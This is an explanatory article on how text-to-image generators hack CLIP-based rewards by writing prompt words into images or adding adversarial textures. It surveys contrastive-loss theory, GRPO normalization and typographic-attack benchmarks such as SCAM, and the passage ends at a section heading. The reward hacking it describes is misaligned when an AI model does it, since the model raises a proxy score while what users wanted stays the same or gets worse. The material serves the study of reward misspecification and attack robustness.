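# How image generators exploit CLIP-based rewards: written prompt words and adversarial image features

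## CLIP and its use as a reward for image generators

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. The closeness of the two lists is a measure of how well the text fits the image. Text-to-image generators produce a picture from a written request called a prompt. Researchers who work on these generators also use CLIP's measure as a reward, which is a number they try to maximize through training or search.

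A generator can raise its CLIP score without improving the image. It can write words from the prompt into the image, or add visual features that mean nothing to a person but still raise the score. Both exploits depend on how CLIP computes the score and on how strongly and by what method an optimizer tries to increase it.

### Two encoders and one loss

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the original CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs using 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. The texts were whatever accompanied the images online, including comments as well as descriptions.

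CLIP's developers first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognize object classes three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted which words the caption contained, regardless of order. They then replaced word prediction with the easier task of matching each image with its text as a whole, which improved efficiency by another factor of four. CLIP therefore only had to distinguish the right text from the other candidates, without generating a description itself.

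The mechanics are as follows. An image encoder (a convolutional network or a vision transformer) and a text encoder (a transformer) each output a vector, and a learned linear map carries both vectors into one shared space. In the version known as ViT-B/32 the image enters as a square of 224 by 224 pixels, which the encoder divides into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, and the whole picture comes out as 512 numbers. Write $v_i$ for the vector of the $i$-th image in a batch of $N$ pairs and $c_j$ for the vector of the $j$-th text. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

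$$s_{ij}=\cos(v_i,c_j)=\frac{v_i\cdot c_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert c_j\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training divides every similarity by a temperature $\tau$, turns the results into probabilities, and minimizes this loss:

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

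In this contrastive loss, the left-hand logarithm penalizes a low probability for the right text given the image, and the right-hand logarithm penalizes a low probability for the right image given the text. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own text and 32,767 wrong ones. They started the temperature $\tau$ at 0.07 and let training adjust it. They capped the multiplier $1/\tau$, known as the logit scale, at 100 because training became unstable above that.

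A high logit scale makes small differences decisive. Take an image with two candidate captions at similarities of 0.30 and 0.25. At a scale of 100 these become 30 and 25, and the first caption gets a probability of

$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{25}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5}}\approx 0.993$$

At the starting temperature of 0.07 the same two captions would come out at about 0.67 and 0.33.

By the same arithmetic, a good match in a full batch can have a similarity far below 1. If all 32,767 wrong texts had the same similarity to the image, the right text's similarity would need to be only about 0.10 higher to give it half the probability, and about 0.15 higher to give it 99 per cent. Real batches are less tidy, since some wrong texts nearly fit. Adding a constant to every similarity in the batch would not change the loss, so training fixes the gaps between similarities but leaves their absolute level largely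 free.

### CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the similarity into a metric for automatic image captioning. With $v$ for the image vector and $c$ for the caption vector, their formula is

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\cdot\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

Hessel and colleagues put "A photo depicts" in front of each caption, which slightly improved agreement with human judges. Across their datasets, they never observed a negative cosine, and values ranged from roughly zero to roughly 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly zero to one, though a score above 1 is still possible. This makes the scores easier to read without changing their ranking. They warned that the factor suits only ViT-B/32, because a larger CLIP model could produce a different range of values.

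The evidence that CLIPScore tracks human judgement was good by the standards of the time. On a set of Flickr photographs whose captions people had graded from 1 to 4, its rank correlation with those grades was 51.2 (where 100 is perfect agreement), against 44.9 for SPICE, an older metric that needs several human-written captions for comparison. Given a correct caption and a copy with one noun phrase changed, such as "motorcycle" to "bicycle", CLIPScore rated the correct one higher in 87.2 per cent of cases.

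But both tests hold the photograph fixed and vary the caption, and nobody had produced those captions to score well with CLIP. When CLIP is used as a reward, the prompt stays fixed while the image varies, and an optimizer favours images because they score well. A high correlation with human grades on ordinary photographs is therefore little evidence that CLIP's scores would match human grades on these images.

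### Preference models made from CLIP

Several later scorers keep CLIP's encoders but change what they measure. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the most common, PickScore and HPSv2, as CLIP fine-tuned on datasets of human preferences between images. This fine-tuning changes the encoders' weights, but PickScore, at least, still compares an image vector with a prompt vector. *Keystone* (2026), a paper on searching among candidate images, defines PickScore as a scaled similarity between image and prompt.

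The Aesthetic Score is further from CLIP's original purpose because it doesn't use the prompt. It feeds CLIP's image features to a small network that outputs a single rating. ImageReward often appears in the same tables, but it is built on another vision-language model, BLIP, with layers in which text and image features interact before the score is computed.

A CLIP-based reward is any score that is computed with CLIP's encoders and used as a target to maximize. Examples are plain similarity, CLIPScore, aesthetic predictors, and CLIP-derived preference models such as PickScore and HPS. The preference models learned from human choices, but it is unclear whether this makes them harder to fool than plain similarity, and an early result is not encouraging. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had visible structural defects and one that had none. HPS gave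 the image without defects the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, where chance would give 50%.

### Four ways to push a generator toward a higher score

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion or flow models. They start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps, usually in a compressed "latent" representation that a decoder then turns into pixels. From here on, $x$ is the finished image, $c$ is the prompt itself, and $r(x,c)$ is the reward.

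The most direct method leaves the generator's weights alone and alters a single image. CLIP is differentiable, so one can compute how the score would change with each pixel and repeatedly adjust the image to raise it, $x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x r(x,c)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. When this is done on raw pixels, nothing keeps the result looking like a picture. Optimizing the latent code constrains the result more, because the decoder limits what can appear. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a related method that optimizes the path from noise to image during generation, using either CLIPScore or PickScore as the reward. With CLIPScore as the target, the method also achieved the best VQAScore, an alignment measure that uses a multimodal language model in place of CLIP, on all three generators tested. The paper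 presents this, along with competitive results on three more metrics, as evidence that the gain is genuine. It is some evidence, but two of those three metrics, HPSv2 and PickScore, are themselves fine-tuned CLIP models.

Instead of changing one image, a developer can pass the reward gradient on into the generator's weights $\theta$, so that every later image scores higher:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial x}\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}$$

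Reward backpropagation passes the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels back through the decoder and the denoising steps. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) applies this to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-Klein, with HPSv2.1 as the reward. It compares against earlier methods of the same family: ReFL, DRaFT-LV, DRTune and LeapAlign.

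Policy-gradient reinforcement learning needs no derivative of the reward. It treats the denoising steps as a sequence of random choices, scores the finished image, and makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. A popular variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws several images for the same prompt and gives image $i$ an "advantage" relative to its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

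This formula magnifies small differences between CLIP similarities, which fall in a narrow range. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups of four CLIPScores, one running from 0.360 to 0.390 in steps of 0.01 and the other from 0.366 to 0.369 in steps of 0.001. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups the same advantages of −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342. A difference of a thousandth, which may well be noise, therefore moves the weights as strongly as a difference ten times larger. If some irrelevant feature of an image adds a thousandth to its score, training will reinforce that feature.

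The last method generates many images from different random noise and keeps the one with the highest score, without training or altering anything. *ProxySearch* (2026) includes one set of such searches using PickScore and another using HPSv2. *Keystone* describes a version that needs less computation, in which HPSv2.1 and ImageReward score unfinished previews as well as final images.

The main practical difference among these methods is what information they use from the scorer. Pixel or latent optimization and training by backpropagation use the reward gradient, which gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, whether or not a person would notice a change in that direction. Reinforcement learning and best-of-many selection use only the score itself. Selection also chooses only among images from the unaltered generator, so its optimization pressure grows only with the number of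 samples. Hong and colleagues report an earlier conjecture that using the gradient makes a method more prone to exploit the reward. This is plausible, but their own experiments show that reinforcement learning can also exploit the reward.

### CLIP rewards in current use

Researchers still optimize image generators against CLIP, although it is more than five years old and newer scorers built on large multimodal models exist. In *ReCAST*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore together for 120 steps, then for 60 more with a fourth reward added. The fourth reward was OCR in one branch, which used software to read the text in images generated from prompts that asked for written words, and GenEval in the other, which automatically checks whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position. *Scaling Reinforcement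 Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) reports results for the same generator and the same mixture of CLIP, PickScore and HPS rewards. The four methods it compares end with CLIPScores between 0.280 and 0.296.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, also trained image generators on CLIP similarity alone. In 300 iterations, the CLIP reward of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, rose from 0.225 to 0.323, 0.334 or 0.343, depending on the algorithm. The reward of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 0.228 to 0.303 at best. These increases are very large relative to the range of zero to 0.4 that Hessel and colleagues observed, though a different CLIP version may have a different range.

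Scores from different papers can't be compared directly, even when they have the same name. The CLIPScores above appear to be cosines without the factor of 2.5, while *Keystone* multiplies the cosine by 100. PickScore is near 0.9 in Chen and colleagues' tables and above 23 in the velocity-matching paper.

Training methods now normally combine several rewards, and plain CLIP similarity is usually used alongside others. In Hong and colleagues' survey of earlier training methods, for example, DanceGRPO and AR-GRPO both combine CLIP with HPSv2.1, and Flow-GRPO combines PickScore with GenEval. All of these experiments use openly released generators, so they are not evidence of what companies optimize in closed commercial generators, which could be quite different.

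### Reward hacking and the two exploits

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. Hong and colleagues define it slightly more narrowly, requiring performance on the true objective to get worse. The wider definition suits image generators better, because a useless addition to a picture can raise its score without making it a better or worse depiction.

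On either definition, a rising score alone does not prove hacking. Liang and colleagues report an increase from 0.225 to 0.343, which could reflect much better depiction, hacking, or some of each. Only a second measure that was not optimized can distinguish these. Chen and colleagues provide such measures. In their GenEval branch, with the reward weights held constant over the denoising steps, CLIPScore rose from 0.240 to 0.299 and the other three training rewards also rose, but HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, fell from 9.19 to 8.02. The fall is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, and it can't be attributed to CLIP because four rewards were optimized together. In their OCR branch, CLIPScore rose from 0.271 to 0.313, but the prompts asked for lettering, and some of the rise may come from the lettering itself.

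*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training through the gradient of a single CLIP-derived reward, HPSv2.1, raised that reward's score while other reward metrics and visible quality declined. When Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro on HPS with reinforcement learning, the images similarly became vivid and over-saturated and matched the prompt less closely. The metrics began to collapse shortly after 1,200 training steps.

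Prompt-word rendering and adversarial image features are the two forms of reward hacking that matter most for CLIP. Suppose the prompt is "a fox asleep on a red sofa". In prompt-word rendering, the generator paints the words "fox" and "red sofa" on the wall behind a poorly drawn animal, which raises CLIP's similarity score although the prompt doesn't mention text. With adversarial image features, the generator raises the score by covering the picture with a faint texture that no person would recognize as a fox or a sofa.

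Writing prompt words into an image is the generator's version of a typographic attack, in which someone adds written words to an image or object so that a model responds to the words instead of what is shown. Adversarial features correspond to adversarial images, which someone optimizes to get a high score from a model even though a person doesn't see in them what the score implies. Both exploits differ from CLIP's bag-of-words behaviour, its tendency to score a caption by which words it contains and largely ignore their order, although this weakness may make it easier to earn reward for a few isolated words.

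Written prompt words are also easier to detect than adversarial features. People can see lettering in an image, and OCR can flag it automatically. A faint texture may escape a human reviewer, and even a visible one is hard to tell from a change of style. Recent studies of reward hacking mostly concern visible failures that don't involve text. Hong and colleagues stress garish colour and distorted limbs, while Liang and colleagues describe recurring styles and missing backgrounds. These defects could equally come from features that CLIP-based scorers overvalue or from a real human taste for vivid pictures that the preference models learned too strongly.

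## Why similarity can rise without a better picture: the theoretical argument

CLIP's training tests whether the model can match images with their captions, not whether the images depict what the captions describe. Any feature that helps with matching lowers the contrastive loss. A fox's shape is one such feature, and so is the word "fox" on a sign, if captions tend to repeat the words on signs.

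### What the contrastive loss rewards

A batch of 32,768 pairs is $2^{15}$ pairs, so picking out the right caption takes 15 bits of information, as much as the answers to fifteen yes-or-no questions. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the general form:

$$I(V;C)\ \geq\ \ln N-L$$

Here $I(V;C)$ is mutual information, a measure of how much an image's vector reveals about its caption's vector. $N$ is the batch size and $L$ the loss. With $N=32{,}768$, the logarithm is about 10.4 nats, or 15 bits. A loss near zero therefore guarantees about 15 bits of shared information, but information from a printed title counts as much as information about animals and furniture.

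One can also work out which score would minimize the loss. Take an image $x$ and several candidate captions, of which one really accompanied the image and the others come at random from the whole dataset. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate $c_i$ is the real one is proportional to $p(c_i\mid x)/p(c_i)$, that is, to how much more common the caption is with this image than in general. CLIP's training takes the same probability to be proportional to $e^{s(x,c_i)/\tau}$. The two agree when

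$$\frac{s(x,c)}{\tau}=\ln\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c)}+b(x)$$

where $b(x)$ can be any number that is the same for all captions of that image. *OODBench* (2026), a paper on testing vision-language models with unusual images, includes this derivation. The leftover $b(x)$ would be a problem for a reward, because a reward compares different images for one prompt. But CLIP's loss also has a second half that picks the right image for each caption, and a $b(x)$ that varied between images would spoil those choices. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, restate the result for both halves together in the limit of very large batches. Only a single constant remains free, and the rest is the logarithm above, known as pointwise mutual information.

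Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often than chance an image and a caption occur together, not whether the image depicts what the caption describes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one web caption in 10,000 mentions a fox, and that captions do so for one in ten photographs of foxes but one in five images with the word "FOX" in large letters. The ideal score is then $\ln(0.1/0.0001)\approx 6.9$ for the photographs and $\ln(0.2/0.0001)\approx 7.6$ for the lettering, so a perfectly trained scorer would rate the lettering higher. With other frequencies the photographs would score higher, so the argument depends on how often training captions are actually printed in their images.

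Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They gave every image in two captioned datasets, Flickr30k and MS-COCO, its own number, which they overlaid on the image in handwritten digits and added to the end of its captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP on this data and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. With the digits present, both models matched test images and captions perfectly. Without the digits, VSE++ scored zero, and CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning. CLIP had lost some of its ability to recognize content, although that content was still in every training image.

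As a control, Bleeker and colleagues put the digits only on the images or only in the captions, and CLIP's performance did not fall. Digits on an image help match it to a caption only if the caption repeats them, and when it did not, CLIP ignored them. They also varied how many different numbers they used. With more numbers, the digits identified a pair better, and performance fell further once the digits were removed. They tried two changes to training as remedies, which reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

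This result shows that the loss permits such a shortcut and that even a pretrained CLIP will learn it. It doesn't show how much the original CLIP relied on printed words, because the digits identified every pair perfectly and were unrelated to the picture. Text in web images is often missing and, when present, is often related to the scene.

Experiments on contrastive learning with images alone have given mixed results. Chen (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, found that a few bits of an easily learned shared feature can suppress or even completely prevent the learning of other features. But *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on how hard the matching is. On synthetic images that varied in colour, texture and shape, easy matching with a high temperature produced encoders that represented colour well and the other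 two badly. Harder matching improved the representation of the other features but made that of the easy one somewhat worse. CLIP was trained with enormous batches and a temperature that could fall as low as 0.01, so it was under more pressure than most models to learn several features at once. The most likely result is an encoder that uses both what an image depicts and the words written in it.

The score CLIP computes also differs from the ideal score. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), an overview of multimodal learning, cites a proof that vectors of $d$ numbers can't reproduce the ideal exactly when the table of ideal scores is too complex (when its rank exceeds $d+1$). This limit is also relevant to how well CLIP can represent composition. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) argues that representations need not capture pointwise mutual information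 at all, because the ideal can fall to minus infinity for pairs that never occur together, while a cosine has a fixed range. So the formula describes what the loss favours, and real encoders only approximate it. The approximation errors are not aimed at making the score a better measure of depiction, so they give little reason to trust it more.

### Small changes to every pixel

Suppose now that CLIP's score were a fair measure of depiction on every photograph ever taken. It could still be easy to raise by changes too small to see, because an image has so many pixels. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the reward with respect to the $i$-th input value, and let $\delta_i$ be a change to that value of at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction. For small changes,

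$$r(x+\delta,c)\approx r(x,c)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. The best possible rise is therefore about

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 input values. Take an invented mean absolute gradient of 0.0002, and let $\varepsilon$ be 1/255, a single step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The rise is then

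$$150{,}528\times 0.0002\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx 0.12$$

Cosine similarities for real images and captions range from about 0 to 0.4, so this increase would turn a mediocre score of 0.20 into an excellent 0.32. Each pixel contributes only a tiny part of the increase.

Random changes of the same size would barely move the score, because most of their effects cancel. If all the gradients were equal in size, a random choice of signs would typically move the score by $\varepsilon\times 0.0002\times\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.0003, which is nearly 400 times less. An encoder can therefore be very stable under random noise and still be easy to fool with a chosen pattern, so tests with random noise are poor evidence that a reward is safe to optimize.

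This calculation is a straight-line approximation, and the gradient changes as the image moves, so the true rise could be smaller or larger. It also doesn't show how big CLIP's gradients are. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) provides an early sign that they are big enough for a small change to raise the score substantially. A one-step attack of this kind on a natural image produced an almost identical image with a much higher CLIP score.

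When a generator makes the picture, the optimizer can't set each pixel freely, which should help but isn't always enough. Liu and colleagues took BigGAN, an older image generator, started from a latent code that produced a dog, and adjusted the code to maximize CLIP similarity with "A photo of a cat". The similarity rose, but the picture remained a dog with slightly different colours. They then maximized the average similarity over randomly shifted, resized, recoloured and partly blanked copies of the picture, and the dog became a white cat. So the generator could draw a cat, and a cat scored well, but following the gradient of the plain score first led to an easier way to raise the similarity. Liu and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate the need for their method.

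This local argument applies only weakly to reinforcement learning and best-of-many selection, which have to come across an exploit in the generator's own output.

### Search beyond natural images

The reward is $r=q+e$, where $q$ is the score the picture should get and $e$ is CLIP's error. An optimizer that maximizes $r$ favours images with a high $q$ or a high $e$. If it searched only ordinary photographs, where $e$ is usually small, most of the gain in $r$ would come from $q$.

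There are $256^{150{,}528}$ possible images at 224 by 224 pixels, a number with over 362,000 digits, and CLIP was trained on 400 million. Theoretical guarantees about CLIP cover only images like those in the data. For instance, Uesaka and colleagues prove that if the score is within $\Delta$ of the ideal for every image that has some probability of occurring in the data, then the loss of a simple classifier built on CLIP's vectors worsens by at most $2\Delta$. The error on all other images is not bounded, so the largest could be enormous even if the average error on photographs is tiny.

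No generator reaches all of these images, though, and training usually starts from one that produces decent pictures. An idealized model of training shows how much this matters. Sun and colleagues analyse an objective that rewards a high average score and penalizes departure from the generator's starting distribution $\pi_0$. Its exact maximizer is a standard result:

$$\pi(x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,c)}$$

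The number $\lambda$ measures how strongly training optimizes the reward, and it grows as the penalty weakens. Sun and colleagues derive the version for a single small step, in which an image's probability changes in proportion to its current probability times its advantage. In both versions, an image that the generator never produces gains no probability, however high its reward.

Take an invented generator with three kinds of output. Ordinary pictures have a reward of 0.30 and make up almost 99 per cent of the total. Pictures with prompt words written in them have a reward of 0.34 and make up 1 per cent. Pictures with a meaningless texture have a reward of 0.38 but occur only once in 100 million. The formula gives these shares after training:

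| Pressure $\lambda$ | Ordinary pictures | Prompt words | Meaningless texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.000001% |
| 50 | 93% | 7% | below 0.001% |
| 200 | 3% | 97% | 0.3% |
| 400 | below 0.001% | 10% | 90% |

Under light optimization pressure, the generator hardly changes. Under medium pressure it mostly produces the common exploit, and under heavy pressure it switches to the rarer exploit, which scores higher. A short training run can therefore show no exploit or only the common one, while a longer run with the same reward shows the rarer one.

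The formula treats every image separately, but in real training the generator's weights are shared between images. A tendency that raises the reward for one prompt can therefore spread to others, and can even lead to pictures that the original generator would never have made. Reward backpropagation is even less constrained, because the gradient can point toward a pattern that has not yet appeared in any sample.

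Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, add that the room for genuine improvement differs between prompts. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found clearly different reward ranges, with a lower maximum for some prompts than for others. They argue that existing methods cause hacking by aiming at one global target $C$, with a loss of the form $C-r$. The constant $C$ can't be the cause, because it doesn't affect the gradient. But a weaker version of the argument seems right. A loss of this form keeps pushing the reward up after a prompt has reached the best score that a genuine picture can earn, and any further gain has to come from errors in the reward.

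Their measurements fit that picture. On two datasets of human choices between images, CLIP gave the preferred image the higher score only 60.3 per cent of the time, against 72.9 per cent for HPS, so its errors are large even before anyone optimizes against it. Ba and colleagues also trained on CLIP alone and tracked two preference models, HPS and another called HP:

| Training step | CLIP | HPS | HP |
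|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +3.40% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

The first half of the CLIP gain came with almost no loss in HP. In the last 100 steps, CLIP rose by less than one percentage point while HP fell by more than three. This pattern is expected if genuine improvements run out first, although it could also reflect a real trade-off between matching the prompt and looking attractive. ICT, another reward model that Ba and colleagues had introduced earlier, rose by 6.16 per cent over the same 400 steps, which somewhat favours the trade-off reading. In a separate test on Parti-Prompts, the best checkpoint from CLIP-only training scored slightly higher on HPS than the original model (0.2915 against 0.2856), so stopping in time evidently made a difference.

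### How group normalization magnifies trivial gains

In GRPO, the pressure to raise the score doesn't fade once all the images for a prompt score about the same, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. Sun and colleagues prove that, for large groups, this multiplies the expected advantage by roughly $1/\sigma$. They also point out that CLIP and HPSv2.1 give very similar scores to different images for the same prompt, so $\sigma$ is usually small and the multiplier large.

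If three images score 0.300, 0.302 and 0.304, their mean is 0.302 and their standard deviation is about 0.0016. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore multiplies each score's difference from the mean by about 600. The advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as they would be for any three evenly spaced scores.

GRPO's normalization preserves the ranking of images within a group but changes how much each prompt affects the weights. A prompt for which all the images are equally good gets as much influence as one for which one image shows the right animal and another doesn't. Once a generator can no longer raise its score for a prompt by making a better picture, the remaining differences in score are trivial, but GRPO still updates the weights as strongly as it would for large differences.

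Sun and colleagues attribute these trivial differences to noise. Random noise would be fairly harmless because it would favour different features in different groups, and the effects would mostly cancel over many groups. But CLIP always gives the same image the same score. If a few stray letters or a certain grain add 0.002 every time they appear, the advantage favours them every time, and even a small difference can lead the generator to produce them more and more often.

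The proof concerns the size of the advantages, and the paper's experiments don't isolate its consequences for CLIP because Sun and colleagues trained on CLIP and HPSv2.1 together. With standard normalization, FLUX.1-dev's score on GenEval, an automatic check of objects and their attributes, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. CLIPScore didn't rise meaningfully during that training, so if the generator was exploiting a reward, it was probably HPSv2.1.

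### Which exploit a generator will find

We can't tell from theory alone whether a given generator will write its prompts into its pictures, cover the pictures with texture, or do neither. In the model above, the outcome depended on each exploit's reward and on how often the generator produced it at the start, and both have to be measured. A generator that can't form legible letters will rarely get the bonus for a printed word, however large it is. One that was trained on posters and book covers may write words often enough at the start that a few hundred training steps make them common.

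The training method also affects which exploit is likely to appear. Choosing the best of 16 images can favour lettering that the generator already produces occasionally, but it has almost no chance of finding a precise pattern across 150,000 input values. Backpropagation can build such a pattern from nothing. It may have more trouble producing lettering, because the gradient gives little guidance if the score barely rises until a word is readable. Whether this is true of CLIP depends on how its score responds to partial and misspelled words.

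## Tests on photographs with words added

Writing prompt words into an image increases a generator's reward only if those words raise CLIP's similarity score. Most of the evidence comes from classification tests, in which researchers add a wrong word to a photograph and check whether CLIP, with its weights unchanged, still matches the photograph to the right label.

### The labelled apple

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) ran the first tests of this kind two months after CLIP's release, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They had found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. They suspected that handwriting alone could make the model misclassify an image, so they put wrong labels on common objects. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reported that CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten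 "iPod" note on it as an iPod.

To measure how often such an attack works beyond a few staged photographs, Goh and colleagues also ran an automatic version on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes of object. They printed the same text at eight fixed positions on every photograph, which changed about 7 to 8 per cent of the pixels. They counted an attack as successful if the model's top answer changed to the intended class.

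| Text on the photograph | Intended class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

Before the attack, CLIP classified 74.2 per cent of the photographs correctly. Of the four added texts, only "shark" is part of the name of its class. The other three are merely associated with their classes, so CLIP can treat a written word as evidence for something it doesn't name.

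These rates overstate the effect of an average word. Goh and colleagues found their texts either by looking for units that responded to particular words or by trying short class names and keeping the effective ones. The success rates in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also come from linear probes, classifiers trained on CLIP's image features, so they don't involve similarity to a caption.

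Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, tried a much wider range of words. They took all 579 one-word class names in ImageNet and printed each on all 30,940 photographs that their encoder had classified correctly, about 18 million attacks in total. The encoder was an open version of ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion web images with captions, and this time it chose the class whose name was most similar to the image. Wang and colleagues sorted the words into three groups by how often they moved photographs into the written class: less than 5 per cent of the time, 5 to 20 per cent, or more than 20 per cent. In a fair number of cases the word changed the answer to a third class, neither the correct one nor the written one.

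### SCAM

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, built a set of 1,162 real photographs, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. Nine people took the photographs with their own smartphones, indoors and outdoors. The set covers 660 different objects and 206 attack words. It is larger and more varied than RTA-100, an earlier set with 1,000 photographs, 100 objects and 100 words. PAINT has 110 photographs, and the set by Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau has 180.

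Every photograph also has two edited copies. In the first, called NoSCAM, Westerhoff and colleagues covered the writing with the colour of the note, leaving the note blank. In the second, called SynthSCAM, they added the word back in a standard typeface. Both copies include the note, so a difference in accuracy between them comes from the word.

Each photograph had two possible labels, the object shown and the word written on it, such as "clock" and "taxi". Westerhoff and colleagues put each label into 32 caption templates ("a blurry photo of the ..."), averaged the resulting text vectors, and took as the answer the label whose average was closer to the image vector by cosine similarity. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

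Across 99 encoders, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwriting and 36 percentage points with typed words. The average hides a wide spread:

| Encoder and training data | No word | Handwritten | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
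| ViT-B/16, SigLIP on WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| ViT-B/16, CommonPool filtered by text | 98.4% | 91.8% | 85.1% |

Most of OpenAI's original encoders scored below 50 per cent, so they usually matched the photograph to the written word instead of the object. ViT-B/32, the version used in CLIPScore, did better with handwriting, but when the words were typed, it matched two thirds of the photographs to the word.

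The average also includes some very weak encoders, whose accuracy had little room to fall. The weakest scored between 73 and 77 per cent with or without the handwriting, presumably because they had never learned to recognise written words. Among encoders that scored over 90 per cent on the clean copies, handwriting succeeded on about 31 per cent of photographs and typed words on about 43 per cent. Typed words succeeded on 95 per cent of the photographs on which handwriting did, so tests with digitally added text can reasonably replace staged photographs.

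### Model size, patch size and training data

Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear relation between an encoder's size and its loss of accuracy, but smaller patches generally made encoders more vulnerable. Among encoders trained on LAION-2B, accuracy with handwriting was 74.7 per cent for patches 32 pixels wide and 69.2 per cent for patches 16 pixels wide, and most encoders with 14-pixel patches scored between 62 and 63. The encoders with the smallest patches are also larger models, so the best comparison is between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which differ mainly in patch size. ViT-B/32 did better for five of the six training sets on which the two can be compared, probably because smaller patches make small letters easier to read.

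Training data made a bigger difference. The accuracy of ViT-B/16 ranged from 39.7 per cent with OpenAI's data to 91.8 per cent with a text-filtered part of CommonPool, a public pool of web images. Accuracy was 88.7 per cent with unfiltered CommonPool data, but fell to 71.2 per cent when the dataset's makers kept only the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored highly. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passed the older model's weakness on to the new one. That would make sense if lettering raises the similarity between an image and its caption, because the filter would then favour images with lettering.

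Some of the other gaps probably reflect the amount of training, since an encoder trained for longer may be better at reading words in images. According to the model labels, the robust CommonPool encoders processed about 1 billion samples during training, and the LAION-2B version processed 34 billion. On another dataset, DataComp, ViT-B/16 scored 80.1 per cent after about 1 billion samples from the smaller version and 68.4 per cent after 13 billion from the larger one.

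The loss function may matter too. SigLIP is a relative of CLIP whose loss is computed for each image-text pair separately, without comparing the pair to the rest of the batch. It scored 75.8 per cent, compared with 69.0 for CLIP on the same data, but there were only two models of each kind. Accuracy also fell as the sticky note took up more of the picture.

### Language models that see through CLIP

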